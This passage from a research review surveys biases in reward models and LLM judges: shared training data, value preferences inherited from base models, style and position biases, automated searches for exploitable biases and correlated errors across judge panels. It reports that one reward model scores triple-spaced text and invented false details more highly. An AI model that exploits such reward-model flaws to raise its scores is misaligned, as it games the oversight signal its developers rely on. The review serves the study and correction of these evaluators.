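*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) points out that developers often train reward models on the same few public preference datasets. Even datasets with different names can contain some of the same data. The RLHFlow mixture, for example, combines eight earlier collections, including HH-RLHF, SHP, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, so a reward model trained on it would share some training labels with one trained on UltraFeedback.

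The newer Skywork models, which were three of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, have a similar history. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), their developers built the SynPref-40M collection from publicly available preference pairs and removed duplicates across sources. This keeps a pair from counting twice within the collection, but it doesn't make the resulting models independent of others trained on the same public sources.

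Counting datasets by name can therefore exaggerate how varied the evidence is. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) tests reward models on 24,806 pairs from four datasets, before excluding repeated prompts. Two of the four are versions of UltraFeedback and together supply 89% of the pairs. To account for this, some of the study's analyses treat the two as one family.

Filtering can also spread one model's preferences into a new dataset. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) combined parts of five preference datasets into UltraMix. They used the reward model FsfairX as an independent check on whether the preferred response in each pair was better, and it agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in four of the datasets. But FsfairX had been trained on the RLHFlow mixture, which includes UltraFeedback and a version of HelpSteer, two of the datasets it was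 checking. It also strongly favours bold text, so selecting pairs by its scores could strengthen a bias towards bold text in the new dataset. However, a comparison with a second reward model led to similar conclusions.

Training datasets for chat models often reuse existing data. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that most new open datasets rework existing ones and that data written from scratch is scarce. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) traced the ancestry of such datasets and found that the same source can enter a collection by several routes. In two collections, exact duplicates made up 5.30% and 46.48% of the examples. Both contain instructions and answers, not preference pairs, so the percentages can't be applied to preference data.

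### Labels and responses from the same models

Datasets with no pairs in common can still share a labeller. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half the labels in the RLHFlow mixture, and that language models wrote about 90% of its responses. If GPT-4 overrates a feature, every dataset it labels may have the same bias, and so may the reward models trained on those datasets.

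*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares two ways of labelling the same responses. In one version, GPT-4o chose the better response, and in the other, a rule always preferred the response from the larger model. The policy trained on GPT-4o's choices wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the one trained on the rule, probably because GPT-4o favoured longer responses and the policy learned this from its labels. The comparison is useful because only the labels changed, but it measures the length of a policy's answers, not a reward model's scores.

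Liu and colleagues found signs of a different bias in ArmoRM, which often scored responses from Llama 3 8B above those from the much larger Llama 3 and 3.1 70B models. To compensate, they subtracted 0.1 from the scores of Llama 3 8B responses and 0.05 from those of Llama 3 70B responses when choosing which pairs to keep. They still used ArmoRM's original scores to decide which response in each pair counted as preferred.

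If the preferred response always comes from one model and the rejected response from another, a network can also learn to recognise the models' styles without judging quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that length was an easy shortcut of this kind for Qwen pairs and Gemma pairs, but not for Olmo 2 pairs. Formatting features such as bold text and hash marks also made it easy to tell preferred from rejected responses.

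Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models learn such associations from human labels too. PRISM contains responses from 21 chat models, and the model that wrote a response was the strongest predictor of how the reward models behaved. They favoured particular chat models, broadly the ones people preferred, and had to memorise the cases in which a usually less popular model won. In Community, all the responses to a given prompt came from the same model, so the source model couldn't predict which one a reward model favoured. The reward models memorised preferences from a second recruitment wave, which had brought in more people with less education.

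A bias caused by how one dataset's annotators were recruited shouldn't affect reward models trained on other datasets. But if one chat model wrote the winning responses in many datasets, reward models trained on them could all learn to prefer its style. The Skywork data could have a similar problem, because Llama 3 models wrote both responses in 73% of the original pairs.

### Separating the data from the base model

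Researchers could isolate the effect of data by training one base model on several datasets with the same recipe, then measuring each reward model's biases on the same counterfactual pairs. They would repeat this with a second base model. If a bias changes sign with the dataset but not with the base model, it comes from the data. The datasets would need different responses and labellers, because otherwise they might all share the same bias. Having several labellers judge the same set of responses would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the responses.

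Zhang and colleagues ran part of this experiment when they added biased pairs, but they used only one base model. Liu and colleagues trained two base models on each of three datasets. The table gives the trained models' accuracy on Chat Hard, RewardBench's section of adversarial pairs.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow mixture, 700,000 pairs | 67.3% | 71.7% |
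| Skywork sources before filtering, 378,000 pairs | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Skywork data, about 80,000 pairs | 87.3% | 91.4% |

Accuracy changed by about 20 points when the dataset changed, for both base models, but by only 3 to 4.5 points when the base model changed. The overlap between some Skywork prompts and the benchmark doesn't explain the gap between datasets. After Liu and colleagues removed most of the overlapping pairs and retrained, the two models still scored 88.4% and 89.9%, and the RLHFlow mixture had more overlapping prompts than the original Skywork data.

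Djuhera and colleagues used a similar design to train policies directly on preference pairs. They trained a Llama and a Qwen model on each of five datasets with identical settings. The same three datasets produced the best average benchmark scores for both models, in the same order. In both experiments, the effect of a dataset largely carried over from one base model to another.

Both experiments measured accuracy or general ability, which can change without any particular bias changing. Testing Liu and colleagues' six reward models on the counterfactual pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues would show whether preferences for lists, jargon and length also depend on the preference data.

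## Biases that stay with one base model or training recipe

Researchers can isolate the base model's contribution to a bias by training several base models on the same dataset with the same recipe. Any consistent difference between the resulting reward models then comes from the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* and found that some of a base model's preferences remain after training on tens of thousands of preference pairs.

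### Scoring every token as a reply

Their method needs no rewritten responses. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. For a question with a one-word answer, researchers can have a reward model score every token on the list as the reply. This shows exactly which one-token answers the model scores highest and lowest.

The group introduced the method in a 2025 paper, using the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one from Google's Gemma and one from Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". Across ten reward models in the top 40 of the same leaderboard, all built to represent human preferences, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently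 they ranked the tokens. The rest came from other sources, such as data, size or training recipe.

To see whether "Love" and "Freedom" were part of a wider pattern, Christian and colleagues used a psychologists' dictionary that separates words about achieving individual goals (agency), such as "success" and "capability", from words about relationships (communion), such as "friends". The same ten reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, scored these words as replies to 54 questions, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

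When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, which would not happen if the models gave certain words high scores just because they are common, for example. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Three developers had contributed models on both bases, so differences between developers are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

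The Llama-based models favour agency only relative to the Gemma-based models, and still have more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

A second dictionary, which sorts words by moral theme, gave less clear results. When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group ranked the words higher both times, which looks more like a preference for the words than for the values they name.

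"Love" and "freedom" are different answers, not the same answer presented in two ways, so these are differences in values rather than biases towards a surface feature. The study also has no human baseline for how highly each word should score, but it can show how much of a base model's values remain after reward training.

### How much preference data it takes to close the gap

The split between agency and communion exists before reward training begins. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to each of 82 nouns as the reply. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher, while Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

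To compare the two models across all the tokens they share, the team turned the difference between them into a score. With p as a token's probability under Gemma and q as its probability under Llama, the score is

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

The score is positive when Llama is more likely than Gemma to write the token. The factor ½(p + q) keeps the score near zero for tokens that neither model would write. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 tokens and "Love" second lowest. The lowest was the double asterisk that starts bold text in Markdown, so these two small models differed most in formatting. With larger Gemma models, the asterisk effect nearly disappeared and "Love" scored lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 and a Gemma 2 model.

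For the controlled experiment, the team trained reward models from the same two small models with identical settings, using either the Skywork data (about 77,000 pairs) or subsets of a separate collection, Unified Feedback (13,000 to 106,000 pairs). On the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first few thousand of about 9,600 training steps, and then stayed roughly constant. During training, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families", but the gap did not close.

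The amount of data mattered more than its source, which made little difference. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference between Gemma and Llama, which is more than the whole Skywork dataset. Each run went through its data twice, so a larger dataset also meant more training steps. Extra steps alone probably don't explain the improvement, because the gap in the Skywork run stopped shrinking well before the run ended.

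The figure of 100,000 may also depend on the training method. The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model's weights and trains small additions to them. Training all the weights might remove more of the base model's preferences with less data.

Two other results suggest that 100,000 pairs isn't a general threshold. A reward model the team built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its distance from the Llama-based model didn't shrink during training on the Skywork data, and remained after training on 106,000 pairs. Public GRM reward models built on Gemma and Llama also show a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs. GRM training includes a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and Christian and colleagues suggest that this part of the training recipe may preserve the base model's biases as well.

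The experiment covers values, so it doesn't show whether preferences for length, lists or flattery also come from the base model. Running counterfactual pairs for those features through the team's published trained checkpoints would test this directly.

### Preferences for a particular model's style

Fein and colleagues tested something closer to a surface feature, which is whether reward models favour text that resembles one language model's writing. Let s_m(y | x) be the average log-probability per byte that language model m assigns to response y. A bland sentence is probable under almost any model, so they subtracted the median over the other models in a panel of ten:

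Δs_m = s_m(y | x) − median of s_p(y | x) over the other models p

A positive value means the response is more typical of m than of the rest. They correlated this value with the reward on 4,800 responses by 24 language models to prompts from real users.

The correlations were weak, averaging between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value for each of the five reward models, though they reached 0.37 for single language models. As a rough estimate from the squared correlations, style accounts for about 1% of the variation in how a reward model ranks the responses on average, and about 14% at most. The table shows four of the ten styles.

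| Reward model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | +0.27 | +0.11 | +0.01 | −0.12 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.25 | +0.19 | −0.21 | +0.05 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.24 | +0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.37 | +0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| DeBERTa | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.16 | −0.23 |

All five reward models give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B. The test doesn't hold quality constant, so this may be a shared bias, or such text may be better.

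The Llama 2 column is more informative because the reward models disagree about the same responses. All three Skywork models score text typical of Llama 2 lower, although they have different base models. The Allen Institute's model has the same base as the first Skywork model but is neutral toward this text, so the penalty follows the Skywork recipe, not the base model. DeBERTa scores this text higher.

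Fein and colleagues did not consistently find that reward models favour the style of their own base model, though they mention earlier work that found a slight tendency to do so. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B has a correlation of 0.06 with that model's style, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3.1. The one built on Qwen3 0.6B has a correlation of −0.05 with its own base's style.

These correlations pool responses to different prompts, so some of them may reflect which prompts receive high scores. A stricter test would have one language model rewrite another's response in its own style and then compare the scores of the original and the rewrite.

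### Preferences for an answer's position

An LLM judge can favour whichever response comes first. A reward model can't, but when a question lists several possible answers, its score could still wrongly depend on where the correct one appears in the list. Fein and colleagues tested this with questions that ended in "The answer is either" followed by four options, and compared accuracy when the correct option came first and when it came last.

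DeBERTa was more accurate when the correct option came last, and the other four were more accurate when it came first. The models had divided in the same way over padded maths solutions. The size of the effect varied with both the model and the questions:

| Reward model | School maths | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.2 points | 19.1 | 12.8 | 24.1 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 18.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
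| Skywork, Llama 8B | 24.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 7.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 4.4 | 3.3 | 9.5 | 21.1 |

The Skywork Llama model has a large position bias on maths and none on BigBench, while the smallest Skywork model has the reverse pattern. The BigBench results contradict the conclusion one would draw from maths questions alone, that the bias comes from the Llama base.

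### Automated searches for unknown biases

Researchers chose all the biases above in advance, but *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose them. The model read sampled responses with their rewards and suggested features that high-scoring responses seemed to share. For each suggestion, another model made minimal edits to responses to add the feature. A feature counted as a bias if the edits raised the average reward but an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the edited version less than half the time. The search kept the most promising suggestions, generated variations of them and repeated the process.

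The search targeted the Skywork V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested. It covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases, 10 of which held up on new prompts with edits by three different rewriting models.

One of the ten was a preference for three spaces between words in answers to questions about politics. The search found it after two wrong guesses. The first, prompted by a typo in a sampled response, was that the reward model rewarded spelling errors, and the second was that it rewarded repeated words. It penalised spelling errors by 0.40 points and repeated words by 0.76. The search then tried extra spacing, which raised the reward by 0.91, and triple spacing, which raised it by 0.41. Claude preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. The effect appeared on most but not all conversational topics.

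Another of the ten led the team to test whether invented details raise the reward. On questions about events that never happened, adding specific but false information raised the reward by an average of 2.52 points, but Claude preferred the edited answers 15.6% of the time.

The team also tested seven familiar formatting features. On a broad mix of prompts, the reward model favoured bold text but none of the other six, including lists. It strongly favoured lists only when users asked for a how-to guide. Two studies using different prompts could therefore disagree about whether this model has a list bias.

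Wang and colleagues tested only the Skywork V2 family, so it isn't yet known whether other reward models also give higher scores to responses with triple spacing or invented details. Testing them should be fairly cheap, because most of the cost came from the calls to Claude, and its judgments of the existing pairs can be reused.

The method also misses biases that the reward model and the judge share. It looks for features that raise the reward model's score and lower the judge's, so it filters out any feature that both overrate. If Claude favored Markdown as much as most of the judges tested so far, the search would discard Markdown as a candidate. Such searches will tend to find biases peculiar to the reward model, so their results aren't a representative sample of all its biases.

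*RewardExplainer* ran a smaller search on a different reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. It found six candidate biases in 50 pairs of responses, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and quantified uncertainty. The contrast with triple spacing is weak evidence of how the two models differ, because the prompts and search methods also differed.

### The same kind of search on LLM judges

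*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searched for biases in seven open LLM judges separately, which allows some comparison between them. A larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, rewrote the worse answer in each pair to include a known bias. When the judge then chose that answer, it had to explain why, and the larger model checked the explanation for new biases. *BiasScope* kept a new bias if adding it to the worse answers raised the judge's error rate on JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs with objectively correct labels.

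The search found between 14 and 48 biases per judge. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the number fell from 48 for the smallest model to 19 for the largest. The team also published the lists from a separate run with judges built on Qwen, Llama and Mistral. All three lists include length bias, confirmation bias, "action bias" (preferring answers that offer concrete steps, even dangerous ones) and "moral licensing" (accepting questionable content that comes with ethical caveats). Only the Llama list includes hindsight bias. The Mistral list includes "speciesism", based on a verdict about whether a pufferfish could hold public office.

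The overlap is weaker evidence of shared biases than it seems. One model named the biases for all three judges and may have reused the same labels. A bias also only had to raise a judge's error rate by any amount to be listed. For the Qwen3 8B judge, adding moral licensing raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs, and the judge's error rate on the unaltered pairs varied by as much between rounds. The entries that appear on only one list are no more reliable. The search found more biases when it had more data, so a bias could be missing from a list because the search ended too early.

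Many of the biases may also be forms of length bias. Rewriting the worse answers made them longer and raised the Llama judge's error rate on RewardBench from 24.9% to 46.4%. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to about their original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. This removed 18.5 points of the 21.5-point increase, yet they cite the remaining 3 points as proof that length isn't the main cause. Shortening an answer can also damage it, so length probably accounts for somewhat less than 18.5 points.

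To test whether biases found on one judge affect others, the team added ten biases from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to JudgeBench and measured the errors of five much larger judges. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% to 74.7% and that of ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 from 11.9% to 20.4%, with the other three in between. However, the new benchmark kept only items that another judge, Qwen3 32B, had got wrong in both orders. Such items would probably be harder than average even without the added biases. Comparing the original and altered versions of the same items would separate the effect of the biases from that of item difficulty.

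### Whether a shared preference has a shared cause inside the model

Two reward models that favour bold text might do so through the same internal mechanism or different ones. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to look for the mechanism. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to express a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable. For example, one in the third layer of Llama 3.1 8B responds to the asterisks around bold text.

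GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown, each with a plain version of the same text. The team ran both versions through a reward model and picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the Markdown. Most of the top 100 candidate features were in layers 1 to 3. The team then set the ten chosen features to zero whenever the model scored a response.

They measured the effect on RM-Bench, which pairs a correct answer with a wrong one and presents each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. The correct answer has the more elaborate style on Easy items, the two styles match on Normal items, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style on Hard items. A reward model whose scores didn't depend on style would be about equally accurate on all three types of item.

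To test whether the mechanism was shared, the team found ten features in a Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B and removed the same ten from five other reward models with that base. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the removal.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | 87.8 → 75.9 | 73.4 → 70.0 | 47.5 → 56.1 | 69.5 → 67.3 |
| URM | 83.9 → 72.7 | 73.7 → 72.6 | 53.7 → 67.9 | 70.5 → 71.1 |
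| Allen Institute, from the pretrained model | 85.5 → 72.4 | 73.3 → 70.1 | 51.0 → 52.3 | 69.9 → 64.9 |
| Allen Institute, from the instruction-tuned model | 90.7 → 75.9 | 75.8 → 75.7 | 43.8 → 52.0 | 70.1 → 67.9 |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 54.2 | 73.8 → 63.4 | 33.9 → 62.3 | 66.5 → 60.0 |

Hard accuracy rose in all five, so each model's score depends on at least some of the same features. But the results varied widely. In URM, the three accuracies ended up close together with almost no loss on Normal items, which is nearly ideal. Tulu 3 became less accurate on Easy items than on Hard ones, so it favored plainer answers, and it lost 10 points on Normal items, where style can't help or hurt. The first Allen Institute model lost 13 points on Easy items and gained little on Hard ones. Average accuracy fell in four of the five.

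Features chosen separately for each model did less damage. In Tulu 3, they raised Hard accuracy by 10.3 points and lowered Easy accuracy by only 5.5. The models seem to recognise Markdown in much the same way, but they differ in how much weight they give it. The similarity is unsurprising because the models inherit their early layers from one base model, and reward training appears to change those layers little.

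Sun and colleagues also applied the method to a Gemma-based reward model, where Hard accuracy rose from 39.1% to 44.8%. They used a different dictionary and searched for features again, so the result shows that the procedure works on another base, but not that the two bases share a mechanism.

Models can also store the same information differently. Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell padded maths solutions from concise ones using a reward model's final-layer activations. They then removed the single direction the classifier relied on and trained a new classifier. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score fell from 0.996 to 0.509 for the Allen Institute's model, but only from 1.000 to 0.770 for the smallest Skywork model. Both models penalise padding on these problems, but the first stores length information almost entirely along one direction, while the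 second spreads it over several. A third project, reward-lens, reports opposite signs for two reward models, but it tested only two or three pairs, too few to rule out that the difference comes from the particular examples used.

### Reusing a correction to the training data

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, looked for the cause in the preference data instead. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on the Skywork data, then estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench. The estimate for one pair is

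χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L]

where φ is the loss on one part of RM-Bench, ℓ is the loss on the training pair and L is the average training loss. The covariance is taken over many slightly different versions of the trained weights. If the versions that fit a pair unusually well also do well on Hard items, χ is negative, and more weight on that pair should lower the Hard loss.

The team used these estimates to choose a weight for every pair, aiming to raise accuracy on Hard items and lower it on Easy ones, and then retrained the model from scratch. Over five seeds, Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, while overall accuracy barely changed.

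The same weights also reduced the bias in reward models built on Gemma 2 2B and 27B, without any new estimates, but they worked only partially on Llama 3.1 8B. If the bias depended on the data alone, the weights should work equally well on any model. Partial transfer suggests that many of the same pairs lead both families to favour elaborate presentation, but that a pair's effect also depends on what the base model has learned. Alternatively, the strength of the correction may have suited Gemma better than Llama.

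The two RM-Bench studies together allow a rough comparison of how base model and training recipe affect style bias, measured as the difference between a reward model's Easy and Hard accuracy. The difference is 45 points for the uncorrected Gemma 2 9B model and 42 for the Llama-based Skywork model that Sun and colleagues studied, which was trained on an earlier version of the same data. Among the six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, which have different developers and recipes, it ranges from 30 to 58. In these figures, changing the base while keeping similar data made less difference to style bias than changing the recipe while keeping the base. However, the comparison between bases relies on only one pair of models, trained by different teams.

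## How often different evaluators make the same mistake

Teams often use several judges, hoping that when one is wrong, the others will outvote it. Whether that works depends on how often the judges are wrong about the same items. Knowing that they all favor lists or flattery isn't enough to determine how often that happens.

### The effective number of votes

Suppose k judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have the same φ coefficient. If one judge's errors have variance σ², the average of k judges has an error variance of σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average of n independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the panel is worth:

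n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel of k judges is worth k independent votes when φ is 0 and one vote when φ is 1. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ, so a panel of judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 is never worth more than two independent votes.

Kohli applied this formula to the nine judges of sentence pairs, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among the 100 human annotators. The judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%, and the mean φ over the 36 pairs of judges was 0.391. The panel was therefore worth

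9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 votes

Five of these judges would already provide 1.96 votes on average, and an unlimited number of similar ones would provide only about 2.6.

The judges were often wrong on the same items, including 51 that all nine got wrong, so their unanimous answers are less reliable than they seem. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time, while the real panel was right 72.0% of the time.

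The results were similar on three other tasks:

| Task | Mean φ | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing between two explanations, AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing between two responses, RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

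The last column overstates how well a single judge would do in practice, because picking the best one requires knowing the right answers. A panel can also outperform all its members even when it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling e-commerce data, used 21 combinations of judge and prompt with a mean error correlation of 0.36. The panel had only about 2.6 effective votes but beat every individual judge.

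### What an average correlation leaves out

The formula describes the variance of an average, and two panels with the same φ can behave very differently when they vote. Here are two invented panels of three evaluators, A, B and C, each judging four items:

| Item | Wrong in panel 1 | Wrong in panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | nobody |

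In both panels, each evaluator is wrong on half the items, and any two are wrong together on a quarter of them. This is the rate we would expect if their errors were independent, so φ is 0 and both panels have three effective votes. But a majority vote is right on three items in panel 1 and on only one in panel 2. Only panel 1 has an item that every evaluator gets wrong.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group of models fails together, and in practice they seem to understate it. In its data, 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, which is still above the prediction. A program checked the answers, so no judge's opinion affected the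 result, but the models were solving problems, not evaluating responses.

### Accuracy and common origins

Kim and colleagues also studied models answering questions. When two of the 71 models on the HELM leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions have up to ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

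They then used regression to see which pairs of models agreed most. The table gives the estimated change in agreement, in percentage points. The last row combines three of their coefficients.

| Difference between pairs of models | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

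On HELM, accuracy mattered about six times as much as a shared developer for how often models made the same mistake. Picking the most accurate model from each company, the obvious way to assemble a panel, may therefore do little to avoid shared mistakes.

Part of the accuracy effect may have little to do with how the models were built. Accurate models rule out the absurd options, so when they err, they tend to pick the one plausible wrong answer, and often make the same mistake as a result. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and ignores how hard each question is.

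They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to an evaluator's work. Two models' deviations from human ratings were again more strongly correlated when both were accurate. Having the same developer had an effect small enough to be due to chance.

Evidence is mixed on whether LLM judges from the same developer share more errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's panel, the gap on MNLI was only about 0.05, though only two pairs of judges shared a developer. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between two judges from different developers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

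### Repeated votes and a different kind of judge

Yang and colleagues measured the error correlation in juries made up of one model sampled several times, using LLMBar, the benchmark from their padding test. The correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. By the formula above, five votes from one Qwen3 judge are worth at most 1.05 independent votes, and five from a MiniMax judge about 1.3 to 1.4. Taking five votes instead of one raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 judge from 46.3% to 48.2%.

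These figures measure how consistently a judge repeats its own errors, so they aren't comparable with correlations between different judges. MiniMax's lower figure may only mean that its verdicts vary more from one sample to the next. Yang and colleagues also tried juries of different models. These were still less accurate than they would have been if the jurors' errors were independent. All the jurors had the same prompt.

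*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges that differ much more. Decision models return only a probability for each permitted answer, so they can't write out their reasoning as an LLM judge does. The study tested two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against fast LLMs from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five scored responses on the same criteria.

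From each of seven sets of responses with graded scores, the researchers took the 12 errors about which a decision model was most confident. They then checked whether the three LLM judges had given the same wrong score:

| Decision model | Repeated by LLM judges | Expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 verdicts (86.5%) | 47.9% |

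The expected rates are high because they include each LLM judge's general harshness. They measure how often the judge gave that wrong score to other responses with the same criterion and correct score. The most confident errors are also an extreme sample. Across all of Jev's errors, the judges repeated the error more often than expected, by 19 to 34 points on six of the seven sets and by 9 points on the other.

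Evaluators with different designs may still share an origin. Decider is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and its published training code uses a model closely related to the OpenAI judge in the comparison to label some examples. TypeSafe doesn't disclose what Jev was trained on.

### Hard items and doubtful labels

Evaluators can fail together because some items are hard. Kohli's shuffling test, which left a φ of only 0.06, suggests that difficulty explains a small part of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.30. Kohli also estimated that difficulty accounted for 6.8% of the 22-point gap between the real panel and an independent one, or 13.5% with a finer grouping of items.

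All these checks define difficulty by how much people disagree. A question that is easy for people can be hard for every language model, and the checks would count the resulting errors as unexplained correlation.

Doubtful labels matter more for the items that the whole panel gets wrong. Of the 51 such items, 36 were in the third of the dataset with the most human disagreement, and on 22 no answer had the support of half the annotators. On average, 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's answer, which the label counted as wrong. Discarding those 22 items still leaves 29, far more than would be expected if the evaluators made errors independently. Disagreement among raters was even more common in the comparison with decision models. Among items where several people had rated each response, raters were divided on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors.

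Labels can also be wrong. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) notes that GPT-4 decided some of the labels in RewardBench's Chat Hard section, so a judge that disagrees with GPT-4 there may be right. But wrong labels don't seem to be the main reason reward models make the same mistakes on RewardBench. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) sampled 50 of the items that its ten best reward models most often got wrong. Three senior doctoral students in the field relabeled each one, and their majority verdicts matched the original labels 98% of the time.

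### Common prompts and common gaps

An unclear phrase could mislead every judge that reads the same instructions. Kohli reran the nine judges with a reworded prompt, and again with the answer options in reverse order. The effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18, so the shared mistakes did not depend on one particular wording. Every judge still saw the same prompt in each run, so giving each judge a different prompt would be a stronger test. *SynthAVE* comes closer to that test because its panel mixed prompts as well as models. A new prompt added less to the panel than a new model family did.

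Evaluators can also make the same mistake when their instructions leave something out. On six of the seven sets with graded scores, Jev and all three LLM judges scored responses lower on average than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria don't mention. But Decider received the same criteria and scored lower than people on only four of the sets.

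Some shared errors look more like a gap in the models' understanding. On 26 of Kohli's 51 items, the panel wrongly chose "contradiction", the right answer for only 16.5% of the whole dataset. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised φ from 0.391 to 0.456 and slightly lowered the panel's accuracy, to 69.2%. Similar reasoning may have led the judges to similar mistakes.

Rao and Callison-Burch list five possible explanations: missing conventions, overly literal reading, similar training, reluctance to give top scores, and disagreement among raters. They conclude that their data can't distinguish between them.

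### How much surface features explain

No study mentioned here measures how much of the correlation between evaluators' errors comes from length, formatting, tone or any other specific surface feature. The sentence-pair results show that errors can be highly correlated without such biases, because those items contain no competing responses for a judge to prefer on style. The mean φ was 0.391 on those items and 0.440 on RewardBench, where responses differ in length and layout. This difference can't be attributed to style, because the tasks also differ in subject, error rate and number of options.

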